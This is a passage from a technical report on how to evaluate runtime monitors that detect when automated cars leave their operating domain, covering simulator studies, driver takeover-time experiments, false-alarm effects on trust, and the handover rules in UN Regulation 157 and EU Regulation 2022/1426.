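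The car crashes 50 times without the monitor and 28 times with it. The monitor prevents 30 crashes and causes eight, for example by stopping the car in front of a truck. A test on recordings could identify at most the 30 prevented crashes and none of the eight that the monitor causes. The evaluator also has to add up the driving lost in the 942 runs that have no crash with or without the monitor. If the car stopped for good in 200 of them, those 200 trips were not completed.

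Running the same scenarios with and without the monitor also gives a more precise estimate. Only the 38 scenarios in which the outcome changed affect the difference, so the net reduction of 22 crashes has a margin of error of about 12. If the evaluator had used 1,000 scenarios without the monitor and a different 1,000 with it, the margin would be about 17.

A single pair of runs proves little, however, because the traffic around the car changes once it brakes, and after a few seconds the two runs may have little in common. For example, the monitored car may reach a junction five seconds later and meet a truck it would not otherwise have encountered. Evaluators can average out these chance differences by repeating each scenario with different random traffic.

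These simulations also need a comparison with alarms that carry no information, such as the random alarms that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues included in their robot-arm tests. With one control policy, a random alarm came too late on about 73% of the failures that the robot could still have avoided, and in one set of tests a trained monitor's timing was no better than the random alarm's. Another monitor's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637 after they corrected for the length of the runs. Every failure was a timeout, so a monitor could score well by flagging runs that had gone on for a long time. Driving simulations could have a similar problem, because a run that ends in a crash is usually shorter than one that doesn't.

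### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, both with any alarm stopping the car and with alarms having no effect on it. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian walks out from between parked cars. A neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds in the camera image, and the car brakes if a box overlaps a fixed danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm if the contrast of the image falls below a threshold, as it might in fog. It also raises an alarm if a box suddenly appears in front of the car, since the network may have drawn a box where there is no pedestrian.

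They ran the scenario 53 times, for 220 time steps each, and damaged the images in 12 ways. Some imitated weather or light, such as rain, smoke and sun flare. Others imitated faults in the camera or its data, such as noise, missing blocks of pixels and swapped color channels. They then scored the monitor in two ways, using their measures of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
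|---|---|---|---|
| The network's errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Crashes and lost driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored on errors but poor when scored on crashes. The network was wrong on about 25% of images. The monitor caught three quarters of these errors and raised false alarms on fewer than 9% of the other images. Without the monitor, the car crashed in eight of 53 runs (15%). The monitor prevented four of these crashes, but it also reduced the amount of driving by 80%.

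The two results are consistent because a single alarm stops the car and ends the run, and false alarms on 6.5% of images amount to about 14 in a run of 220 images. The error score also counts mistakes anywhere in the image, including a missed pedestrian on the sidewalk whom the car would never have hit.

The scenario also conflicts with one of the monitor's rules. The pedestrian really does appear suddenly, so the monitor may raise an alarm because the network has correctly detected them. If alarms are scored against the network's errors, this one counts as false, even though stopping is the right response and the emergency brake would probably have stopped the vehicle anyway.

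Stopping the car in the first time step of a random 80% of the runs, without using the images, would have prevented about 80% of the crashes on average and reduced driving no more than the monitor did. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the monitor's alarms were better than random stops. They might still be better, because there were only eight crashes and the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes the monitor prevents runs from 16% to 84%.

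### What instant and permanent stops do to the results

Guerin and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions. The car stops from one frame to the next, and it never starts again.

The instant stop makes late alarms look more useful than they are. A real car at 40 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 13 meters to stop. If the alarm comes when the pedestrian is 12 meters away, the simulated car avoids the crash, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. That is still much slower than 40 km/h, so evaluators should record impact speeds as well as crashes.

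But the assumption also helps the car without the monitor, whose own emergency brake stops it just as abruptly. With realistic braking, the unmonitored car would probably have crashed more often, giving the monitor more crashes to prevent. It is therefore unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the monitor's safety gain.

The permanent stop exaggerates the lost driving. A car that stops at step 44 loses 80% of the run if it stays there, but only 18% if it drives on after waiting 40 steps. Restarting would help with a passing sun flare, but a monitor that detects a lasting camera fault would raise another alarm as soon as the car moved.

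Restarting could also undo some of the safety gain. A car that stops before the pedestrian appears and never moves again cannot hit anyone, but one that restarts may arrive just as the pedestrian steps out. As far as the description shows, the street in the scenario has no traffic behind the car that could run into it, so the measured safety gain doesn't include the harm of needless stops.

### Predicting failures a few seconds ahead

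In most simulator studies of monitors, researchers produce crashes, record them, and check afterwards whether the monitor would have raised an alarm in time. The alarm does not affect what the car does.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor that later did badly on the rover. They tested it with three lane-keeping networks on three tracks in the Udacity simulator, at up to 48 km/h. Each network drove in the sunny weather of its training data and in seven other conditions, which combined rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night. The intensity of these conditions rose and fell over 60 seconds. This gave 72 simulations.

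The alarm threshold was set using normal driving alone. A probability distribution was fitted to the autoencoder's errors, and the threshold was the value that only 5%, or only 1%, of normal images should exceed. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road, which left some time for a fallback.

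| Threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal weather | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows |

The introduction to their paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. With three-second windows, a rate of 4.6% is almost one false alarm a minute in normal weather. At the stricter threshold, there are two or three an hour. Most of the false alarms in changed conditions would be correct if the written domain allowed only sunshine.

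SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as shortly before they happened. Stocco and colleagues advise caution here, because conditions on the test tracks were abnormal to some degree nearly all the time. The monitor may have detected the weather rather than the approaching failure, in which case a rain sensor might have worked as well. The scores cover only 526 of the dataset's 765 failures, probably because the rules exclude failures that follow too soon after another one.

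Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with newer monitors on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures came from extreme or milder weather, and others from deliberately faulty driving networks in sunshine. One of the newer monitors, ThirdEye, uses maps of the image regions to which the driving network responds. The others measure how much several outputs for the same image differ. A deep ensemble uses several networks trained from different random starting points, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off random parts of it each time.

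| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | Failures predicted 3 s ahead | Correct alarms, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |

The ensemble of five needs only 2.5 milliseconds per image, so it would be practical in a car. But the comparison favors the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues tried 30 ensembles and 63 versions of dropout, reported the best, and chose the best threshold for each monitor on the same failures. They tested only one version each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They also ran only one simulation of normal driving for each of the three groups of failures. Even if each had lasted ten minutes, 30 minutes without a false alarm would support only a claim that the false-alarm rate is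 below six an hour.

They consider three seconds of warning sufficient at 48 km/h. The car travels 40 meters in that time and needs about 22 to stop at 4 m/s². This leaves 1.3 seconds for the monitor and the car's software to react, which is enough for a stop but far too little for a handover. A car that is about to leave the road also has to steer while it brakes, and the network that normally steers is failing. A run with the fallback connected would show whether the car could do this. Stocco and colleagues listed such a run as future work in 2019.

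In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor on a more complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads the messages between Apollo's detection, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates the risk of a collision in the next few seconds. With false alarms on 5% of frames, it detected 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best earlier monitor in one setting and 29.8 points more in the other. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds in the city.

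At 130 km/h a car covers 152 meters in the median warning time of 4.2 seconds, but it needs 163 meters to stop when braking at 4 m/s². At least half of the warnings would therefore come too late for a stationary obstacle at that speed. A false-alarm rate of 5% of frames is also far too high for the road, as calculated earlier.

Cheng and colleagues also use the monitor's mistakes to choose the next simulations, which then become training data. With the same amount of computation, this improved the monitor more on dangerous situations it had previously missed than choosing scenarios at random or searching for crashes did. This method makes sense for training, but the resulting scenarios are a poor basis for estimating the detection rate on the road, because the search deliberately changes the mix of hazards.

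Older monitors may not work on newer driving models. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested SelfOracle on a model that writes out its reasoning before proposing a path. SelfOracle flagged three of nine unsafe paths, and one of 15 in a harder set. It also raised false alarms on 16 of 91 safe paths. Monitors that use another AI model to judge whether the path matches the stated reasoning flagged more of the unsafe paths, but raised false alarms on 18 to 44 of the 91 safe ones. Some unsafe paths matched the reasoning.

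### Learning the domain from simulated runs

Engineers can also use simulation to decide where the domain should end. They run the driving system in thousands of combinations of rain, light, speed and traffic, and mark each run as acceptable or not. They then train a simple classifier to predict the result from the conditions. Because the classifier will later serve as the monitor, it can use only conditions the car can measure on the road.

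This restriction can force a trade-off between availability and safety. In a hypothetical case, a car in rain of 8 millimeters an hour drives well on 80% of road surfaces but slides on the other 20%, which are worn smooth. The simulator includes the grip of every surface, but the car has only a rain sensor. The classifier must either exclude this rain everywhere, losing the 80% of driving that would have gone well, or accept it and let the car slide on one surface in five. Changing the threshold cannot solve this, but adding a sensor that measures wheel slip could.

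In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) refined the operating domain of an automated parking system. They started with limits from a hazard analysis, then trained decision trees on simulated runs. A decision tree repeatedly splits the runs, for example at a certain speed, until each group contains mostly good or mostly bad runs. Engineers can read the result as a list of rules and check it, which they could not do with a large neural network.

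The example shows why engineers should check such rules. In the same light and fog, one rule places the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h. Another places it inside above 56.64 km/h if the rain is at most 1.84 centimeters an hour. A car at 60 km/h in drizzle satisfies both, so the rules contradict each other. In heavier rain, two other rules place the car inside the domain when visibility is below 2,615 meters and outside it when visibility is better. Few parking cars would reach such speeds, and the tree probably had few runs at those speeds to learn from. Engineers can run more simulations on both sides of each boundary and drop the splits that the new runs don't support.

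Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, also used CARLA to find the conditions in which two driving networks met set safety requirements. The networks followed a straight road and turned at a T-junction, in cloud, rain and fog and at different times of day. In a separate test, Sun marked parts of a simulated town as outside the domain and checked whether a monitor recognized them. The monitor compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on its map, and combines the differences into a probability. Because Sun chose the marked areas, the true moment of exit is known exactly. The test measures whether the monitor recognizes these areas, but the car might have driven through them safely. Scoring the monitor as a classifier also leaves out how much driving the car would have lost.

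### Lowering the speed limit in rain

A car can also respond to worse conditions by restricting its own domain. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, lower the car's speed limit when rain shortens the range of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They calculate the distance the car needs to stop behind a stationary vehicle as

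*D* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the highest acceleration during that time, *μ* the friction between tires and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The speed limit is the value of *v* at which *D* equals the lidar's range. They lower it further if the tires would start to float on the water. The table uses a response time of one second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², both chosen for illustration.

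| Lidar range | Friction | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.5 | 90 km/h |
| 60 m | 0.5 | 65 km/h |
| 60 m | 0.4 | 59 km/h |

At 59 km/h, ten kilometers take about four minutes longer than at 100 km/h. If the car stopped instead, the passengers would have to wait for the rain to end.

Such a monitor's errors vary in size. If the lidar's range has fallen to 60 meters but the monitor estimates 100, the car drives at 90 km/h where 65 would be safe, and would hit a stationary obstacle at about 71 km/h under the same assumptions. If the monitor underestimates the range, the passengers lose a few minutes. A count of missed exits and false alarms would not show these differences, so evaluators should simulate many rain intensities and report impact speeds and lost minutes for each. Yu and colleagues report that their simulated car made safe decisions in rain, but their summary of the findings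 is qualitative and gives no rates for wrong estimates or figures for lost time.

### Planning for an alarm that has not happened yet

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the car can still carry out a fallback when the alarm is raised. A planner can ensure this by choosing only paths from which the fallback remains possible. For example, a car on a motorway may be driving beside a long truck that blocks the way to the shoulder. An ordinary planner would keep the car there, but a fallback-aware planner would drop back a little so that the car could pull over if the monitor raised an alarm in the next second. This adds a few seconds to every trip, including trips without an alarm.

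The planner has to allow for the detection delay. If the monitor takes two seconds to confirm a camera fault at 100 km/h, the car travels another 56 meters, and it must still have a clear path to the shoulder from there. The car also has to carry out the fallback without the faulty sensor, using a path it planned earlier or data from other sensors.

Evaluators can test the fallback-aware planner without a monitor. They can trigger an alarm at random moments in thousands of simulated trips and count how often the car reaches the shoulder, has to stop in its lane, or crashes. They can then repeat the trips with the ordinary planner to measure how the fallback-aware planner changes these outcomes and how much travel time it adds.

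*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a plan if the car would no longer be able to complete its trip, so that it can intervene while recovery is still possible. In runs without faults, where every fallback was needless, the monitor triggered 0.17 fallbacks per run when it looked one step ahead and 1.5 when it looked four steps ahead. The car completed its trip in 83% of runs in both cases. An evaluator who reported only the completion rate would miss the ninefold increase in fallbacks, which would matter to passengers and to the traffic behind. These figures are rough because there were so few runs per setting.

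### What a simulator cannot supply

The person who sets up a simulated test determines how often the car leaves its domain. In the experiment by Stocco and colleagues, 63 of the 72 simulations had abnormal weather or light, and about 28% of the alarms in those simulations were correct at the 5% threshold. Exits are much rarer on the road, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower there. Evaluators therefore have to combine the simulated results with the frequency of exits in real driving.

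Simulated faults also only partly resemble real ones. The rain in the Udacity tests consists of particles drawn in front of the camera, up to 10,000 a second for heavy rain. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens, makes the road reflect headlights and reduces grip. Stocco and colleagues name the weather effects they built as the main threat to the validity of their results. Swapped color channels, one of the faults in the pedestrian experiment, are easy to program, but it is unclear how often a car's camera would produce them. A monitor can learn to recognize the simulator's version of a fault and fail on the real one. This may partly explain why SelfOracle did much better in the MARMOT team's simulator than on their rover, although the vehicles and faults also differed.

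Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. Suppose the car stops needlessly while another driver is following 1.5 seconds behind. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the driver avoids a crash by reacting within 1.5 seconds. If every simulated driver reacts within 1.2 seconds, there will be no rear-end crashes at this distance, however many needless stops the monitor causes. If some drivers take 1.8 seconds because they are looking at a phone, the same stops will cause crashes. The simulated crash risk of a needless stop, which the break-even calculation uses, therefore depends on the reaction times the programmer assumed.

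The same applies to the driver. An evaluator who programs a simulated driver to take over after ten seconds will find that every handover with more than ten seconds of warning succeeds. Real drivers' takeover times vary, and some drivers take the wheel without understanding why the car asked them to.

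## Experiments on how people respond to handover requests

Evaluators need experiments with people to find out whether a handover works. Most of these experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the handover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its range. At that point the driver has only started to drive and may not yet understand what is happening ahead.

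### Average takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time across 520 experimental results was 2.72 seconds. These results, each an average for a group of drivers, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, participants took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a red stop sign. In another, participants saw a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds. People may use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long takeover time is not necessarily a bad sign.

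Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over. Older drivers were not consistently slower. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons took about half a second longer when there was other traffic, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic.

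Response times vary much more without time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watch the system until it asked them to take over. Response times were longer and more varied when drivers were reading. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h).

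### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A handover fails when a particular driver is too slow, and an average of 2.72 seconds against a ten-second time budget shows little about how often that happens. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* recorded 304 takeovers with an average of 3.98 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds. The slowest took 16.3 seconds.

Most takeovers take a few seconds, but some take much longer. A log-normal curve has this shape, and Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their collection of average takeover times better than a normal curve. The table is based on a log-normal curve with the average and standard deviation of the 304 takeovers.

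| Time left for the driver | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 41% |
| 6 s | 13% |
| 8 s | 3.6% |
| 10 s | 1.1% |
| 15 s | 0.06% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because the curve predicts 0.2 takeovers of more than 15 seconds among 304, and there was at least one. With a normal distribution, the figure for ten seconds would have been 0.06% instead of 1.1%.

The monitor's detection delay reduces the time drivers have to take over. If an exit leaves ten seconds and the monitor takes two of them to detect it, the share of drivers who are too slow rises from 1.1% to 3.6%. Evaluators should therefore combine the full distributions of detection delays and takeover times, because adding the two averages misses the cases in which both are long.

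Suppose a fleet drives a million hours, leaves its operating domain once every 100 hours, and gives the driver ten seconds to take over each time. It would make 10,000 handover requests, and more than 100 drivers would not yet have taken over when the ten seconds ran out. A handover can serve as the fallback only if the car can still stop by itself at that point.

Some people do not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that the studies left such cases out, which makes their average response times too short. DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, ran a test-track study with 49 people, described in *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024). Drivers had their hands on the wheel an average of 5.1 seconds after a clear request, but four people made no attempt to take control. If all 49 had received a clear request, four would be 8%, with a 95% confidence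 interval from about 2% to 20%.

The studies in the meta-analysis had about 35 participants on average, too few to show how long the tail of the takeover-time distribution is. Even if all 35 took over in time, the true share of late drivers could be as high as 8%. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot support a general rule about how much time is safe.

### Driving after the takeover

Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers under time pressure took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers have not agreed on how to score the quality of a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went. One of them is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. Some researchers treat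 a long minimum time to collision as a mark of quality, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Abrupt braking also endangers the driver behind, and a score for one car does not measure that risk.

Recordings from real roads show that the danger often continues after the takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, which the driver must supervise constantly. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver or car braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

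The choice of cases partly explains this result, because a car that is still closing in gets closer until braking takes effect. The result does not show that the automation would have done better. These drivers were already supervising, and in about two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering they had acted before the system switched off. A driver who looks up from a book will probably need longer to bring the car under control, and an evaluator who measures only until the first input misses that time.

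### False requests and the "cry wolf" effect

The "cry wolf" hypothesis is that people who receive many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them. If this happens with handover requests, a monitor's false alarms make its correct alarms less useful. An engineer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch more exits might then get fewer successful handovers.

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, tested this in a simulator with 60 drivers aged 20 to 30. Each driver completed six 18-minute drives with 15 events per drive, such as an obstacle that required a takeover or a clear road that did not. The system made an error at one, three or six events per drive. In half of the drives the errors were false requests, and in the other half they were misses, in which an obstacle appeared and the system did not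 request a takeover.

After a false request, drivers responded to the next request 0.14 seconds faster on average. The difference was not statistically significant, and the published test result implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 seconds faster to 0.16 seconds slower. The experiment found no sign that false requests slow later responses (a "cry wolf" effect), and it rules out a large slowdown under these conditions. Drivers did lose trust, however. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every event, and after several errors it never fully recovered to the level seen with a reliable system.

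False requests may make drivers more attentive. In the DEKRA study, participants chose their own activity, such as reading or writing emails, while a hidden safety driver steered the car with a joystick. After several uneventful laps, some received a request for no apparent reason and others received one with the explanation "sensor malfunction". After a false request, people spent about 44% of the time watching the road and the car's controls, compared with 35% before. The explained request had much the same effect, so any request, false or not, seems to increase attention. But drivers who watch the road more get less of the main benefit of a Level 3 car, which is being free to do something else.

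Explanations did matter in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, which compared spoken assistants that gave correct information 67% or 100% of the time. Drivers complied with fewer requests from the less accurate assistant when they had to ask for an explanation, but accuracy made no difference to compliance when the assistant told them at once what was happening and why. This suggests that errors reduce compliance less when drivers can understand them, although drivers who received a full explanation may have been less inclined to check it.

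Drivers may also consider an alarm false when engineers consider it correct. Kass studied such cases in *Unnecessary alarms*, where driver assistance systems gave warnings that were correct according to the algorithm but that drivers hardly responded to. An operating-domain monitor could easily produce such alarms, for example when rain exceeds the specified limit but the car is still driving well. The false-alarm rate that affects trust could therefore be higher than the one in the monitor's test report.

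False requests can also lead people to stop using the system. Chen and Liu cite earlier research in which users often abandoned automation in high-risk settings once its reliability fell below 60%. Participants in an 18-minute experiment have little opportunity to stop, but a car owner can leave the system off for years. This lost availability would not appear in the monitor's log, because a system that is off raises no false alarms.

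### Missed and late requests

Misses did more harm than false requests in all three experiments that included both. The third was an earlier test-track study by DEKRA and TU Dresden, in which 36 people each experienced one false request and three situations in which the car failed to warn them. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted into the opposite lane and swerved around an obstacle that wasn't there.

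| Experiment | False request | Missing request |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Liu, 60 drivers | next takeover 0.14 s faster (not significant) | next takeover 0.41 s slower |
| TU Dresden, 36 drivers | both groups took over successfully | 24–61% of takeovers failed without a second task, 58–89% with one |
| DEKRA, 49 drivers | more time spent watching the road | nobody took over safely in time |

The second column mostly describes the response to one or a few false requests, so the table does not show how drivers would behave after a hundred. The third column shows that a driver cannot be relied on to notice a missed exit. In the DEKRA study, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane. Six people corrected it late and narrowly avoided leaving the lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. All of them had received a request earlier in the drive, so the extra attention it produced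 was not enough. Even in the TU Dresden group whose only task was to watch the car, up to 61% of takeovers failed.

A second task therefore does most harm when the monitor fails to request a takeover. A study published by DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also found, from a meta-analysis and a simulator experiment, that such tasks affect takeover safety especially when people have to recognize the need to take over without a request.

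A more reliable monitor can make its rare misses harder for drivers to handle. In Chen and Liu's experiment, takeovers were on average 0.65 seconds slower when the system missed an event than when it correctly requested a takeover. The gap grew to 1.57 seconds when the system made only one error in 15 events and drivers had a second task. *Do you trust me?* found that, after a couple of hours with a car on public roads, most participants did not intervene when it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The car was handling the hazard, so they had no need to intervene, but the researchers took their inaction as a sign that trust had built up quickly. Evaluators should not assume that drivers will stay as watchful after months of use as they were at first.

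A request can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their abilities. On average, one issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' 520 results, so these requests count as missed exits.

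### Advance notice

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request, for example because it came on a schedule, took over about half a second faster, although this result rests on five or fewer studies. The larger benefit is probably better driving afterwards. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza conclude in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* that earlier requests lead to safer responses to conflicts on the road. Wiedemann recommends in a dissertation that cars let drivers plan their other activities further ahead and tell them which maneuver they will need to perform after the takeover.

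It is less clear how early a request should come. Liang and colleagues propose predicting the individual driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. They calculated an average buffer of 6.0 seconds from earlier studies' recommendations, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. However, nine of the studies in their overview compared several time budgets, and six of those recommended the longest one they tried, so they could not have found the point at which more time stops helping.

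Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve with more notice up to a point and then get worse. Drivers may regard a very early request as a false alarm and decide not to respond. This is a particular risk for operating-domain monitors that rely on maps or weather stations. If the car asks for a takeover because of fog two kilometers ahead, the driver looks up and sees a clear road. Telling the driver the reason and the distance might prevent the misunderstanding, but results on explanations are mixed.

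Engineers could also issue warnings in stages. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. A silent message on the display could therefore give early notice, with a sound only when the driver has to act. A false message would probably annoy people less than a false alarm with sound, so the monitor could send it on weaker evidence. The 60-second countdown suggests that drivers use such notice, but on a motorway a warning that early has to come from maps or weather stations.

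### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained and watching the road. DEKRA's participants, who had a second task in a real car, took 5.1 seconds. Evaluators cannot use a single factor to convert simulator times into road times.

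Repetition makes the laboratory results look better than they should. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, and people respond about one second faster to a second request than to the first. If a car leaves its domain once in 100 hours and its owner uses the system for an hour a day, correct requests come more than three months apart, so the driver may respond to each one almost as if it were the first. One way false requests could help is by giving the driver some practice.

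The error rates in the experiments are also far higher than a carmaker could allow in a car it sells. One false request in an 18-minute drive is about three an hour, and six are 20 an hour. In one condition of *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), four of eight requests were false, and *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) made one alarm in five false in some of its sequences. Researchers need many errors because they have each participant for only an hour or two. The high rates make the lack of a "cry wolf" effect in Chen and Liu's results more convincing in one way, since even 20 false requests an hour did not measurably slow drivers' responses. But their drivers practiced with both kinds of error beforehand and met real obstacles on the same short drive, so they had good reason to take every request seriously.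 In the earlier example with one true alarm in 365, a driver might go for months without a request that mattered.

The participants were also awake and mostly young. DEKRA's *Automated driving* reports that the 36-person study recruited among students and through public networks. The meta-analysis found no consistent age effect, which is reassuring, but drivers who have fallen asleep are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that crashes may come from such extreme cases, which are too rare to appear in an experiment with a few dozen people.

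All of these experiments tested people inside the car, so their results may not carry over to remote assistants. In the earlier staffing example, 25 assistants shared 800 requests an hour, or 32 each. If one request in 365 concerned a true exit, an assistant would get one such request about every 11 hours of work. That is much closer to the conditions in which people might stop taking alarms seriously. A useful experiment would hide a few real hazards among hundreds of needless requests over full shifts, then measure how often assistants tell a car to drive on when it should stay where it is.

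## What regulations and official tests require at the edge of the domain

Carmakers have to decide how long a car should wait for its driver before it stops by itself. Experiments give no single answer, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a wait of at least ten seconds. Rules like this one specify how a car must respond at the edge of its domain, and officials check the response on a test track. The rules contain much less about how often a car may raise a needless alarm.

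### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

The regulation treats an exit differently depending on whether the system knows about it in advance. If it does, as with the junction where the route leaves the motorway, the exit is a planned event, and the system must request a handover early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. Waiting ten seconds and then braking at 4 m/s² takes 524 meters at 130 km/h, as calculated earlier, and 201 meters at 60 km/h.

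When an unplanned event occurs, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the car must request a handover "upon detection". This clause doesn't limit the detection delay, so a monitor could take 20 seconds to recognize fog and still comply if it then raised its alarm at once. Other clauses reduce the danger by requiring the car to adapt its speed to the weather and always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. For a top speed of 130 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a sensor range of at least 150 meters, which assumes braking at 5 m/s². Braking that hard takes 130 meters and leaves about half a second to react. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 163 meters, which exceeds the minimum range.

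After the request, the car keeps driving. It must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it. It may start a minimal-risk maneuver (MRM) only after ten seconds, unless the vehicle or the driving system has a severe failure. Heavy rain on its own is not such a failure, so a car that notices the rain only once it is over the limit has to keep driving in it for ten seconds. At 130 km/h it covers 361 meters in that time, or 261 meters if it slows down at 2 m/s².

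This is safe only if the car can drive reliably that far beyond the declared limit. Manufacturers can ensure this by declaring a limit well below the heaviest rain the car can handle, but automated driving is then unavailable in some conditions in which it would have worked.

During the minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM), the car must aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the least risky place it can reach. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes on the way. After the stop, the system switches off, and the driver can use it again only after restarting the engine. If a driver ignores a false alarm, the car therefore ends up stationary on a motorway with the automation off.

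### Driverless vehicles in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area, trucks that run between hubs, and cars that park themselves. These vehicles must recognize the boundaries of their ODD, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits. The conditions include rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road.

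The manufacturer sets the limits of the operating domain. In a draft, the European Commission (2021) listed the figures to be stated, such as the shortest permitted visibility, the deepest water the vehicle may drive through, and the heaviest rainfall, using an official definition. The final list of conditions includes no method for measuring them. The manufacturer and the approval authority still have to decide whether a rainfall limit applies to rain measured at a weather station or at the windshield.

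When the vehicle reaches the ODD boundary, it must carry out an MRM. Read literally, this requirement doesn't let the vehicle slow down and keep driving instead. But the regulation's definition of a "control strategy" allows lowering the top speed in response to ODD boundaries. A manufacturer can satisfy both provisions by setting a higher rain limit at lower speeds, so that a car that slows down in time stays within its ODD.

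The table compares the two regulations.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can help | a driver who is ready to take over | an operator on board or elsewhere, who may not drive |
| Exit known in advance | request early enough to stop before it | the vehicle must anticipate it |
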